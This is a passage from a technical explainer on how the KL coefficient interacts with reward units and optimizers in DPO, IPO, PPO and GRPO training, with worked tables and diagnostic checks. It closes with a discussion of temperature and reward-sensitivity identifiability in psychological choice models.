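Most developers train language models with AdamW, which removes most of b's effect on step size. AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. Both contain the factor b, so it cancels, except that AdamW adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. That constant matters only when the gradients are tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that it halves the first steps when b is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2. At nine times those values, it shortens the steps by 10%.

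Developers usually set b between 0.01 and 0.2, far above these thresholds, so the HelpSteer3 peak is a warning mainly for people who use SGD, or AdamW with extremely small coefficients. With AdamW on another data set, UltraFeedback, policies trained at b = 10⁻⁶ or below stayed close to the reference, while a policy trained at 0.001 clearly learned.

### Why the loss cannot rank values of b

The standard loss depends on the coefficient b and the margin Δ only through their product, another problem that AdamW does not help with. A margin of 100 nats at b = 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a margin of 50 nats at b = 0.02.

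Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with b = 0.01 and b = 0.02, and halved the learning rate for the larger coefficient. After six epochs the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergence from the reference was 0.81 nats per token at b = 0.01 and 0.28 at b = 0.02. In length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4-turbo's answers, a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers 49% of the time at b = 0.01 and 62% at b = 0.02.

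In a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, the divergences differed by a factor of about 10, although the losses were nearly equal. On a noisier data set, the losses differed by up to 0.03 even though the product of b and the learning rate was the same. To compare runs, Kruzhilov computes −log sigmoid of the policy's own log-probability gap on held-out pairs, with a coefficient of 1 for every run.

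### When every labeler agrees

If all labelers prefer A to B, p is 1 and the best margin is infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then never gives response B, whatever the coefficient. The objective still includes the KL penalty, but an infinite reward gap outweighs any finite penalty.

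Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people would prefer A, three labelers will all choose A 51% of the time. Many data sets have only one label per pair, which makes every pair unanimous. For such a pair considered alone, no value of b gives a finite best margin. The training process stops the margin from growing, which is why Kruzhilov's stopping threshold matters so much. Similar pairs with opposite labels also limit the margin, because the network cannot fit each pair separately.

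Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on a reward model suffers less from this problem. A regularized reward model doesn't fit unanimous labels perfectly, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Label smoothing can partly restore it by keeping the best margin finite. With a target probability of 95% and b = 0.1, that margin is 29 nats.

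### Measuring reward as a probability

Azar and colleagues propose a different remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO). They define the reward of a response as the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from the policy that generated the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it has a fixed unit, and the KL coefficient is the amount of preference probability subtracted for each nat of KL divergence.

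Consider a prompt with two responses, where a share p of labelers prefers A. The two rewards then differ by p − 1/2, so the optimal policy shifts the log-odds by (p − 1/2)/b, where b is now the coefficient in IPO. If everyone prefers A, the shift is 1/(2b). This is the target margin in the IPO loss for a single labeled pair:

(Δ − 1/(2b))².

If labels conflict, some pull the margin toward 1/(2b) and others toward −1/(2b). The average squared error is smallest when the margin is (p − 1/2)/b. The table compares the best margins, in nats, for both methods at a coefficient of 0.1.

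| Labelers who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 14 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

A coefficient cannot be carried over unchanged from DPO to IPO. At the same coefficient, DPO's margin is about four times as large as IPO's for weak preferences, and the ratio is much higher for strong ones. The meaning of β also varies between papers. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use β for the inverse of the coefficient, so their target margin is β/2.

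With a fixed unit, the reward still depends on how noisy the labelers are. If noisier labelers prefer A 62% of the time instead of 73%, IPO's best margin falls from 2.3 to 1.2 nats.

The fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can fit a pair perfectly and still leave the rejected response more probable. If the reference policy favors the rejected response by 8 nats, a target margin of 5 nats leaves that response 3 nats ahead. Making the preferred response more probable would require a coefficient b below 1/16.

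*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither loss controls the probability of each response separately. If training lowers both responses' log-probabilities by 20 nats, the margin stays the same, but the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. With SGD, IPO reverses the effect of b on step size. The initial slope of its loss is 1/b, so lowering b makes the first steps larger.

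### Changing b from pair to pair

Some methods replace the single b with one that varies during training. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, adjust it for each batch:

b_batch = b₀·[1 + α·(M − M₀)].

Here b₀ is a base value such as 0.1, and M is the batch's average implied reward gap, computed as b₀Δ. M₀ is a running average of M, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. A batch with unusually large gaps therefore gets a larger b.

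They compared two versions of a dialogue data set. The low-gap version has the original pairs, and in the high-gap version they replaced each rejected response with one from a small language model. When they raised b from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 42% to 33% on the low-gap data. On the high-gap data, a larger b tended to help. They conclude that easily distinguished pairs need a larger b to prevent overfitting. The versions also differ in where the rejected responses come from, so the gap may not be the only cause of the different results.

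Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that the formula can produce a negative b. With α = 1, this happens when M is more than 1 below M₀. A negative b reverses the loss, so training would favor the rejected responses. Rho instead trains a reward model and weights each pair's loss by the reward gap between its two responses. On a summarization task with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method beat β-DPO by about 5% at standard sampling temperatures. However, it requires the extra reward model that DPO was meant to avoid.

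Wu and colleagues found that setting b separately for each pair during training was unstable. In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set each pair's b before training instead. Three large language models rate, from 0 to 1, how much better the preferred response is and how confident they are. The product of the ratings determines a b between 0.03 and 0.3. For two of four models, this gave higher length-adjusted win rates than DPO with a single tuned b. He, Zhou and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids a separate sweep for each model.

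Both methods generally give a larger b to pairs with a larger gap, but for opposite reasons. Wu and colleagues call a large b conservative, while He and colleagues say that it enforces the preference more strongly. The slope of the loss shows that both descriptions can be right:

| Margin so far (nats) | Slope at b = 0.03 | Slope at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
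| 20 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |

The pair with the larger b starts with ten times as much influence as the other, but by 20 nats it has less than a tenth as much. He and colleagues prove that no fixed weight on the pair's loss can reproduce this change. AdamW does not cancel it, because it rescales a batch's combined gradient rather than each pair's share. For this reason, *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes b as a filter. A large b removes pairs that the model already separates well and puts more weight on pairs it ranks wrongly.

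When b is set separately for each preference pair, it is still a ratio, b_i = β_i/τ_i, of the KL coefficient to the labeling noise. Suppose one pair has b = 0.3 and another has b = 0.03. The first pair may have a KL coefficient ten times as high with the same labeling noise, or a tenth of the labeling noise with the same KL coefficient. Both explanations give the same losses and gradients, so a better policy is not evidence for either.

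The accounts do differ when several pairs share a prompt. The KL penalty applies to the whole distribution of responses to a prompt, so a KL-penalized objective has one β for all pairs that share it. Under such an objective, b can differ between these pairs only if their noise differs. In β-DPO, b can also change when the same pair appears in another batch, even though its labels and the desired strength of the KL penalty are the same, so a batch-level b is better understood as a training schedule.

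### A procedure for setting b

A sweep can start with a single b for the whole dataset, keeping the comparisons, the reference policy, the optimizer, the batch size and the number of epochs fixed. Values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 cover the usual range, and the sweep can continue downward if the best result is at 0.01. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried five values from 0.1 to 0.002, with a default of 0.02 and a learning rate of one millionth. They used online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training.

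With AdamW, the learning rate can stay the same across the sweep. With SGD, it can stay fixed with the centered-softplus loss but should be proportional to 1/b with the standard loss. The best run should be repeated at half and double the learning rate. If the divergence changes a lot, both b and the length of training are limiting the policy.

For every run, log these quantities on held-out prompts:

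- the KL divergence from the reference policy, measured on the trained policy's own responses, both per token and per response
- the average and 95th percentile of the margin Δ in nats, before any multiplication by b
- the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately
- the held-out loss with a coefficient of 1, and the size of the gradient

A good way to choose between runs is to have people or a separate judge compare their responses, and to plot the results against the achieved KL instead of b. If two runs with different values of b reach the same KL and the same quality, that is evidence that the exact value matters little in that range.

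| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| KL and margin near 0, loss stuck near 0.693 | Steps are too small, often because b is tiny | Raise the learning rate or use the centered loss |
| KL near 0, but loss well below 0.693 | b is large, so small margins satisfy the loss | Lower b |
| Margin and KL keep growing while judged quality falls | The policy is overfitting pairs with unanimous labels | Stop earlier, smooth the labels or switch to IPO |
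| Margin grows while both log-probabilities fall sharply | The loss controls only the difference between them | Stop earlier and check samples for unusual text |
| IPO reaches its target, but the rejected response is still more likely | The target is smaller than the reference policy's preference | Lower b |

If new labelers replace the old ones, both groups can judge some of the same pairs, with enough labels per pair to estimate the log-odds. If the new group's log-odds are consistently half as large, halving b keeps the target margins the same.

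## Checking whether the training algorithm respects the ratio

Multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient β by the same constant c leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But training usually stops short of the optimum, and how close it gets can depend on c. Some algorithms also rescale the reward internally, which changes the unit of β. A developer can check a particular program by tracing c through its code.

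### Multiplying the reward and β together

Multiplying both the reward and the KL coefficient by c makes the gradient c times as large, so plain gradient descent takes steps c times as long. Dividing the learning rate by c restores the original run.

The optimizer Adam cancels c almost completely, just as it cancels the coefficient b in DPO. If the scale changes during a run, the cancellation is slower. With common settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), Adam's average of the gradient adapts over about ten steps, but its average of the squared gradient takes about a thousand. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times as large, Adam's updates grow to about five times their normal size within 20 steps, then slowly shrink back.

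Many programs also clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its length exceeds a limit such as 1. Suppose two batches have gradients of length 0.5 and 2. Clipping shortens the second to 1, so it still has twice the influence of the first. With c = 10, the lengths are 5 and 20, and clipping shortens both to 1, so the batches have equal influence. Adam cannot undo this because it receives the gradients after they are clipped. Clipping preserves the balance between reward and penalty within each batch, as long as the program clips their combined gradient.

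Clipping the reward is a more serious problem because it changes the optimum. Suppose a program caps rewards at 5, and two responses earn 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying the rewards and β by c = 10 raises the rewards to 4 and 9, but the cap lowers the 9 to 5. The gap between the rewards therefore only doubles, from 0.5 to 1, while β grows tenfold, so the optimal policy shifts the log-odds only a fifth as far.

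PPO has another kind of clip, which limits how much one batch of data can change a token's probability. The limit is on a ratio of probabilities, so it is not in units of reward, although larger steps reach it sooner. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, point out that this clip does not move a policy once training has settled on it, because the ratio is then 1.

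PPO and similar algorithms weight each response by its advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. Developers often whiten the advantages over each batch, as some do with rewards. If the advantages already include the KL penalty, whitening cancels c. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that whitening also changes the direction of the gradient, and that the mean and standard deviation are noisy in small batches.

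PPO trains a value network to predict returns by minimizing squared error. When returns and predictions are both c times as large, this loss is c² times as large. That matters if the value network shares parameters with the policy, because with c = 10 the value loss grows a hundredfold while the policy loss grows only tenfold, or not at all with whitening. A separate value network avoids this problem but may need longer to warm up. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a network whose predictions start near zero takes longer to learn to predict 50 than 5.

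| Component | Effect of multiplying reward and β by c | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Steps are c times as long | Divide the learning rate by c |
| Adam | Almost none | Usually unnecessary |
| Gradient clipping | Changes which batches reach the limit | Multiply the limit by c |
| Reward clipping | Changes the optimum | Multiply the limits by c |
| Advantage whitening, penalty included | None | Unnecessary |
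| Value loss | c² times as large | Divide its coefficient by c, or by c² with whitening |

### Whether reward normalization is redundant

The same algebra suggests that normalizing the reward in PPO is unnecessary. Suppose the program replaces each reward r with w·r + b before subtracting the KL penalty. The result is

w·r + b − β·log(π/π_ref) = w·[r − (β/w)·log(π/π_ref)] + b.

This is the raw reward penalized with a KL coefficient of β/w, with the result multiplied by w and shifted by b. The value network can learn the shift, so b drops out of the advantages, and whitening the advantages removes w. The value loss grows by a factor of w², but changing its coefficient can offset this.

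Practitioners still find normalization useful. Lambert writes that scaling rewards to between 0 and 1 can make learning more stable, and that whitening rewards or advantages helps even more. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, the TRL library whitens advantages in its version of PPO and describes this as important.

The practitioners' experience is compatible with the algebra, which proves that a run without normalization can make the same updates with the right settings. In practice, a developer might switch to a reward model with scores in the hundreds and leave every setting alone. The KL penalty would then be negligible and the value loss enormous, and normalization prevents both. The experience is therefore good evidence that normalization lets the same default settings work with many reward models, but not that it leads to a better policy than a well-tuned run on raw rewards.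 Testing the second claim would require a comparison in which the raw run used converted values of β and the value-loss coefficient.

The algebra also assumes that w and b stay fixed. They change during training if a run normalizes rewards with batch statistics, so no single β on raw rewards reproduces that run. Larger batches do not stop the statistics from drifting.

### Multiplying only the reward

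If a developer multiplies the reward by c and leaves β unchanged, the effect depends on where the program normalizes and where it adds the KL penalty.

| Design | Only the reward times c | Both times c |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty subtracted from the raw reward | β acts like β/c | Same optimum |
| KL penalty as a separate loss, raw advantages | β acts like β/c | Same optimum |
| Reward normalized, then KL penalty subtracted | No effect | β acts like c·β |
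| Advantages divided by their standard deviation, KL penalty as a separate loss | No effect | β acts like c·β |

*REINFORCE++* whitens only after subtracting the penalty, so it cannot restore a ratio that the developer has changed. The open-source PPO programs that *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* describes normalize the reward before applying the penalty, which removes the effect of any change in the reward's unit.

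Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the KL penalty separate from the reward. It subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's group of responses from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so changing the reward's unit doesn't change the advantages. A developer who converts β for the new unit would therefore introduce an error.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that people who whiten rewards report how spread out the rewards were during training. Without that number, readers cannot convert β back into reward units.

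### The form of the penalty

Two programs with the same β can also penalize the same drift differently. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of the common versions of the KL penalty, assuming the responses come from the current policy. The exact gradient of the KL divergence pushes each response's log-probability down with a weight of log(π/π_ref). Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as PPO does, gives this weight, and so does a separate loss equal to half the squared log-ratio.

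GRPO's separate loss is π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, which gives a weight of 1 − π_ref/π. This is close to the exact weight, log(π/π_ref), while the policy is close to the reference. But if the policy has made a response 100 times as likely, the exact weight is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. If it has made a response 1/100 as likely, the weights are −4.6 and −99. GRPO's loss therefore counteracts large increases in a response's probability less than the exact weight would, and large decreases much more.

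If the program uses the log-ratio itself as a separate loss and differentiates it, the average gradient is zero, so β controls only the amount of noise in the gradient. The logs still look normal because the loss is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

Language models add a complication because each token changes which tokens are likely to follow. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that a separate loss on each token ignores this effect. An early token that leads the policy into text far from the reference receives only its own penalty. In their corrected gradient, the term for each token also includes the penalties on the tokens after it.

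### The price of KL in GRPO

Take a prompt that the policy solves with probability p, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, GRPO's update is

(reward gradient)/√(p(1 − p)) − β·(KL gradient).

Multiplying by √(p(1 − p)) returns the reward to its original unit and makes the KL penalty β·√(p(1 − p)) per nat. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the same effective coefficient for rewards of any kind and gives 0.04 as TRL's default β at the time. With that value, the penalty per nat is 0.02 units of reward on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but only about 0.0056 on a prompt it solves 2% or 98% of the time.

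Small groups reduce the difference, because on hard prompts many groups contain no correct response. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates. All advantages in such a group are zero, so only the KL penalty acts. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the factor by which GRPO multiplies the average reward gradient in groups of any size. For groups of 16 it is 3.16 at a success rate of 5% and 1.87 at 50%, compared with 4.59 and 2 in very large groups. Dividing β by this factor gives the price:

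| Success rate | Price at β = 0.04, very large groups | Price at β = 0.04, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 5% | 0.0087 | 0.013 |
| 2% | 0.0056 | 0.011 |

So β in GRPO has no single value in reward units. It varies with the prompt, the group size and the stage of training.

### Where GRPO settles

The usual formula for the optimum, π_ref·exp(r/β), does not describe where GRPO ends up. Vojnovic and Yun look for policies at which the average update is zero, treating each response as a single choice. For large groups, the condition is

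(r(y) − m)/σ = β·(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. The left side is the advantage, and the right side is the weight from GRPO's penalty. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − x), with x = (r(y) − m)/(β·σ).

The form of GRPO's penalty replaces the exponential with 1/(1 − x). The other change comes from m and σ, which depend on the whole policy. In the usual formula, the shift in log-odds between two responses depends only on their own rewards. In GRPO, it also depends on the other responses' rewards and how often the policy produces those responses.

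With 0/1 rewards, a starting success rate p and a final rate q, the condition becomes

β·(q − p) = √(q(1 − q)).

The table compares its solution with the usual optimum for a starting rate of 20%.

| β | Success rate from π_ref·exp(r/β) | Success rate where GRPO settles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 29% |
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.04 | all but 1 in 18 billion | 99.9% |

If a correct response earned 10 points instead of 1, the usual optimum at β = 1 would rise from 40% to 99.98%, but GRPO would still settle at 67%. Where GRPO settles also depends on the group size. With groups of two, each advantage is 1, −1 or 0, depending only on which response scored higher, and at β = 0.04 the policy settles at 97%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that, for GRPO with 0/1 rewards, the final success rate depends on the starting rate and β, and always exceeds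 the starting rate.

Later work by Yao and colleagues describes the division as a change in the objective. They show that for 0/1 rewards and large groups, GRPO's reward gradient is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate, whereas ordinary training follows the gradient of p. The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the factor that GRPO applies to the reward. Raising the success rate from 2% to 3% increases 2·arcsin(√p) by 0.064, about three times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

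The arcsine's slope grows without limit as the success rate approaches 100%, and it grows faster than that of the ordinary KL penalty. An ordinary penalty therefore cannot stop a policy that is already close enough to 100% from reaching it, whatever β is. GRPO's own penalty can, because it resists eliminating any response that the reference policy gives. This is why the policy in the table still fails one time in a thousand at β = 0.04.

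Yao and colleagues show that subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before the group normalization also changes the objective, because the penalty then affects the group's mean and standard deviation. When every response in a group is correct, their penalized rewards differ only because of the penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to a standard size, however small β is.

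Vojnovic and Yun show that the usual optimum returns if the algorithm both subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation and reweights the penalty so that its gradient matches that of the ordinary KL divergence. Even then, each response counts toward its own group's mean, which multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With groups of four, β acts like 4β/3.

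Evidence is mixed on whether dividing by the standard deviation helps training. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), Ge, Liang and colleagues argue that the division gives each prompt a suitable step size, since the objective curves more sharply on prompts with a larger reward variance. In their experiments it improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning models, found that removing the division made training more stable when nearly all rewards were alike, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates the gradient. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% and 54.4% on grade-school mathematics without the division and 52.6% with it, a difference no larger than the variation between random seeds. Ge and colleagues leave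 out the KL penalty, so their argument concerns only how much each prompt counts. With a penalty, removing the division also changes how strong the penalty is relative to the reward.

### A driving planner that needed a new constant

Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Plan-R1* when they trained a planner for self-driving cars. They first trained a model to predict human driving, then improved it with GRPO, using groups of four simulated trajectories. The reward lay between 0 and 1. It was zero at any step where the car hit something or left the road, and otherwise combined comfort, distance from danger, speed and progress.

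After the first stage, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, so the rewards within each of those groups differed only slightly. Dividing by the standard deviation made these small differences count as much as a crash. The planner's overall score in simulation rose from 85.6 to 88.7 out of 100, but its score for avoiding collisions fell from 94.8 to 93.9.

Tang and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation. That division had multiplied the reward term by at least 2, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. They had tuned the KL coefficient β to 0.1 with the larger reward term, and they argue that without the division the KL penalty would dominate and suppress improvement. To compensate, they divided every centered reward by the same constant, 0.1. The overall score rose to 91.2 and the collision score to 97.3, although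 progress along the route fell from 94.1 to 91.9.

The KL penalty per nat, in reward units, was at most 0.05 with the original division. It would have been 0.1 with no division, and the constant lowered it to 0.01. Tang and colleagues also state that the constant does not affect which policy is optimal, but their proof leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, dividing the reward by a constant k changes the optimal policy in the same way as multiplying β by k.

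Performance was stable for constants from 0.0001 to 0.1. They trained the first stage with AdamW. If they also used it for the second, the constant had little effect on step size and mainly changed the strength of the penalty. Stability over a thousandfold range would then suggest that the penalty was not limiting the policy at those settings. Their argument that the penalty would have dominated without the constant is plausible, but it rests more on algebra than on a direct comparison.

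### Extra successes that weaken the penalty

The ratio can change even if the reward and β stay the same. When a model rarely solves a problem, developers sometimes give it hints or partial solutions so that it produces more correct responses to learn from. Kim and Barke call this enrichment. The training program should then weight each response by π/q, its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. Many programs skip this correction or limit the weights, which can vary enormously for long responses.

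Suppose the hints make every rewarded response α times as likely. Without the correction, the reward gradient becomes α times as large, while the gradient of a separately computed KL penalty stays the same. The update is then

α·(reward gradient) − β·(KL gradient) = α·[(reward gradient) − (β/α)·(KL gradient)].

So the KL coefficient acts like β/α. Changing the learning rate cannot fix this, because it multiplies both terms.

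Kim and Barke simulated the effect with a policy that generates strings of four symbols from an alphabet of three. Strings beginning with 000 received a reward of 1, strings beginning with 11 received 0.5, and all others received 0. The policy started uniform, and the KL coefficient was 0.4. They computed the gradients exactly and ran 400 updates for each of six values of α from 1/16 to 64, adjusting the learning rate so that only the strength of the penalty differed.

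With α above 1, the intended objective rose until about step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising. A developer who monitored only the distorted objective would have seen nothing wrong. With α below 1, training leveled off at a much lower reward.

The formula for the optimum shows how large the distortion can be. The intended objective is 0.09 before training and can reach at most 0.21. With α = 4, the intended coefficient of 0.4 acts like 0.1, and the policy that is optimal for 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.99 at a KL divergence of 3.2 nats. With the coefficient at 0.4, that policy's objective is −0.28, lower than before training. Kim and Barke note that a developer might still prefer the policy for its higher reward. In that case it would be clearer to lower β on purpose.

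Real hints rarely help all correct responses equally. In one example, hints raise the probability of one correct response from 1% to 10% and lower that of another from 4% to 2%. Without correction, the effective reward is 10 for the first response and 0.5 for the second. Changing β cannot fix this, because the distortion alters which correct response the policy learns to prefer.

### A test with three runs

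A developer who doesn't want to trace all this through the code can test the program directly by running it once with the current settings, once with the reward doubled, and once with both the reward and β doubled. Any limits on the reward should double whenever the reward does, but everything else should stay the same, including the prompts, the random seeds and the number of steps. The developer can then measure each trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy on fresh responses to held-out prompts.

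| KL with reward doubled | KL with both doubled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same | The program respects the ratio, and β is in reward units |
| Same | Lower | The program normalizes the reward before the penalty enters |
| Higher | Higher | Longer steps carry the policy further; halve the learning rate and repeat |
| Same | Same | The penalty is too weak to matter, or it has no working gradient |

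The check needs at least two seeds at the current settings, because runs with the same β can end at different divergences. If changing the settings shifts the divergence by less than the gap between seeds, the shift is weak evidence that the change had an effect.

The test also needs a β that is large enough to restrain the policy. With a 0/1 reward, a starting success rate of 20% and β = 1, doubling the reward raises the KL divergence at the usual optimum from 0.11 to 0.47 nats, which is easy to see. At β = 0.04 the divergence is 1.6 nats before and after doubling, because the policy is almost always right in both cases. If the first results show no change between runs, it is worth repeating all three with β at least ten times larger.

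A version of this check that takes less compute compares gradients on a single saved batch. The program computes the reward and penalty parts of the gradient separately, before and after doubling the reward. If the reward part doubles relative to the penalty part, β is in reward units. The checkpoint should come from partway through training, because at the start the policy equals the reference and the penalty has an average gradient of zero.

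## Judging claims about how noisy or rational people are

Suppose two studies offer people the same two slot machines, one that wins 70% of the time and one that wins 30%. In both studies, people who know these odds pick the better machine 77% of the time. The first study codes a win as 100 points and reports an inverse temperature, 1/τ, of 0.03. The second codes a win as 1 point and reports 3. The machines differ in average value by 40 points in the first study and 0.4 points in the second, so the log-odds of picking the better machine are 1.2 in both. Someone who compared only the inverse temperatures would wrongly conclude that people in the second study were a hundred times less noisy.

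Three questions help to avoid this mistake with any reported temperature:

- What is the unit of the reward?
- Who fixed that unit, and how?
- Would the conclusion be the same in another unit?

The unit of reward can change for everyone at once, as when a researcher recodes a win from 1 point to 100. It can also differ from person to person, if a win matters more to some people than to others. Suppose the second study also reported an inverse temperature of 1.5 for patients with depression, who picked the better machine only 65% of the time.

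| Conclusion | If a win is coded as 100 | If a win may matter less to patients |
|---|---|---|
| The patients' inverse temperature is 1.5 | It becomes 0.015 | It could be higher |
| The patients' choices are twice as noisy | Still holds | May fail, because a win could matter half as much to them |
| Patients pick the better machine 65% of the time and controls 77% | Still holds | Still holds |

### Blunted reward or noisier choices

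Psychologists often fit a model in which people learn the value V of each option from experience. After an outcome r, the value of the chosen option changes to

V_new = V + α·(γr − V).

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the reward sensitivity, the weight the person gives to a reward. The person then chooses by the softmax rule with temperature τ.

Let U be the value the same person would have learned with γ = 1, so that U_new = U + α·(r − U). Multiplying this equation by γ gives the equation for V, so if both values start at zero, V = γU on every trial. The softmax uses V/τ, which equals (γ/τ)·U. Choices therefore determine γ/τ, the product of reward sensitivity and inverse temperature, but not γ or τ separately. If γ/τ is half as large in patients as in controls, rewards may matter half as much to patients, or their choices may be twice as noisy. A nonzero starting value that does not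 scale with γ would distinguish the two explanations, but the assumed starting value would then set the unit of value.

The same problem appears in van Maanen and Miletić's *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (2020). They argue that a correlation between a fitted parameter and some trait depends on which other parameter the researcher holds constant. They also note that the learning rate is unaffected, since it is the same whichever parameter is fixed. Their printed formula divides the inverse temperature by γ instead of multiplying the two, which can't be right because it implies that people who care more about rewards choose more randomly. This error doesn't affect their main argument.

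Van Maanen and Miletić illustrate the argument with a simulation of 20 people who each try to detect a signal in noise on 200 trials. A background factor shifts how much evidence each person requires before reporting a signal. When they used the noise as the unit, as is standard, the factor correlated strongly with this criterion, as it should. When they used the strength of the signal as the unit, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise. The change of unit alone does not explain the second result, since the simulation drew noise and signal strength independently of the factor. Estimation error in a small sample may have contributed.

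Their reanalysis of a real experiment is more convincing. In the model it uses, evidence for each answer builds up until it reaches a threshold. When the noise in the build-up is the unit, people who were good at judging time had higher thresholds, which suggests that they were more cautious. When the threshold is the unit, the same people accumulated evidence for the wrong answer more slowly, which suggests that they were better at suppressing irrelevant information. The two results are compatible because the first measures the threshold relative to the noise, and the second measures the speed of accumulation relative to the threshold. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the fit can't justify choosing one unit over the other.

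### Can brain scans separate the explanations?

Doubling the reward sensitivity γ has the same effect on choices as halving the temperature τ, but only γ changes the prediction error, γr − V. This error is the gap between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected, and researchers look for brain signals that follow it. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, show that γ also trades off against the strength of the signal. If the signal is k times the prediction error plus noise, doubling γ has exactly the same effect on it as doubling k. Choices and scans together therefore determine γ/τ and k·γ, but not γ, τ and k separately.

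Scans can still help if k is the same in both groups. Suppose γ/τ and k·γ are both half as large in patients as in controls. Halved reward sensitivity would explain both results. Patients' choices could instead be twice as noisy, with their brain signals also responding half as strongly to the same error. The first explanation is simpler, but the scans support it only as far as there is reason to think k does not differ.

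Katahira and Toyama advise against using fitted reward sensitivities to compare groups in such studies. If the fitted values differ while the true ones are equal, the groups' brain responses will appear to differ. A difference in learning rates can also look like a blunted response. In one of their simulations, two groups of 20 had identical brain responses to prediction errors but learning rates of 0.2 and 0.4. When Katahira and Toyama analyzed both groups with a shared rate of 0.3, the slower learners appeared to respond significantly less.

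### When the two versions of the model differ

Some researchers fit both versions of the learning model and keep the one that fits better. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, with 150 people who played a two-option game twice, about 12 days apart. The better option gave a point 75% of the time and took one away otherwise, and the options swapped roles nine times. The best model overall used reward sensitivities instead of inverse temperatures.

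The best models of the two kinds also differed in structure, so this is not evidence that people differ in reward sensitivity instead of noise. The best sensitivity model had one learning rate and separate sensitivities to wins and losses. The best temperature model had two learning rates, two inverse temperatures and a discount for updating the unchosen option. The two versions also stop being equivalent once wins and losses have separate parameters, because a sensitivity changes how much one outcome adds to a value, whereas a temperature acts on the whole value when the person chooses.

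The separate sensitivities support a conclusion that does not depend on the unit. In the first session, the average sensitivity was 2.05 for wins and −0.70 for losses, so a win moved the value about three times as far as a loss. In the second session, the averages were 2.51 and −0.71. If people had only become less noisy, both numbers should have grown by the same factor. The averages therefore suggest that wins counted for more relative to losses in the second session, whether or not the noise changed.

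### Rationality coefficients in reward learning

Robotics researchers use the same choice model to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, even if nobody lists the options. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping probably had a higher reward than continuing. The probability of each choice follows the softmax rule, and 1/τ is the person's rationality coefficient.

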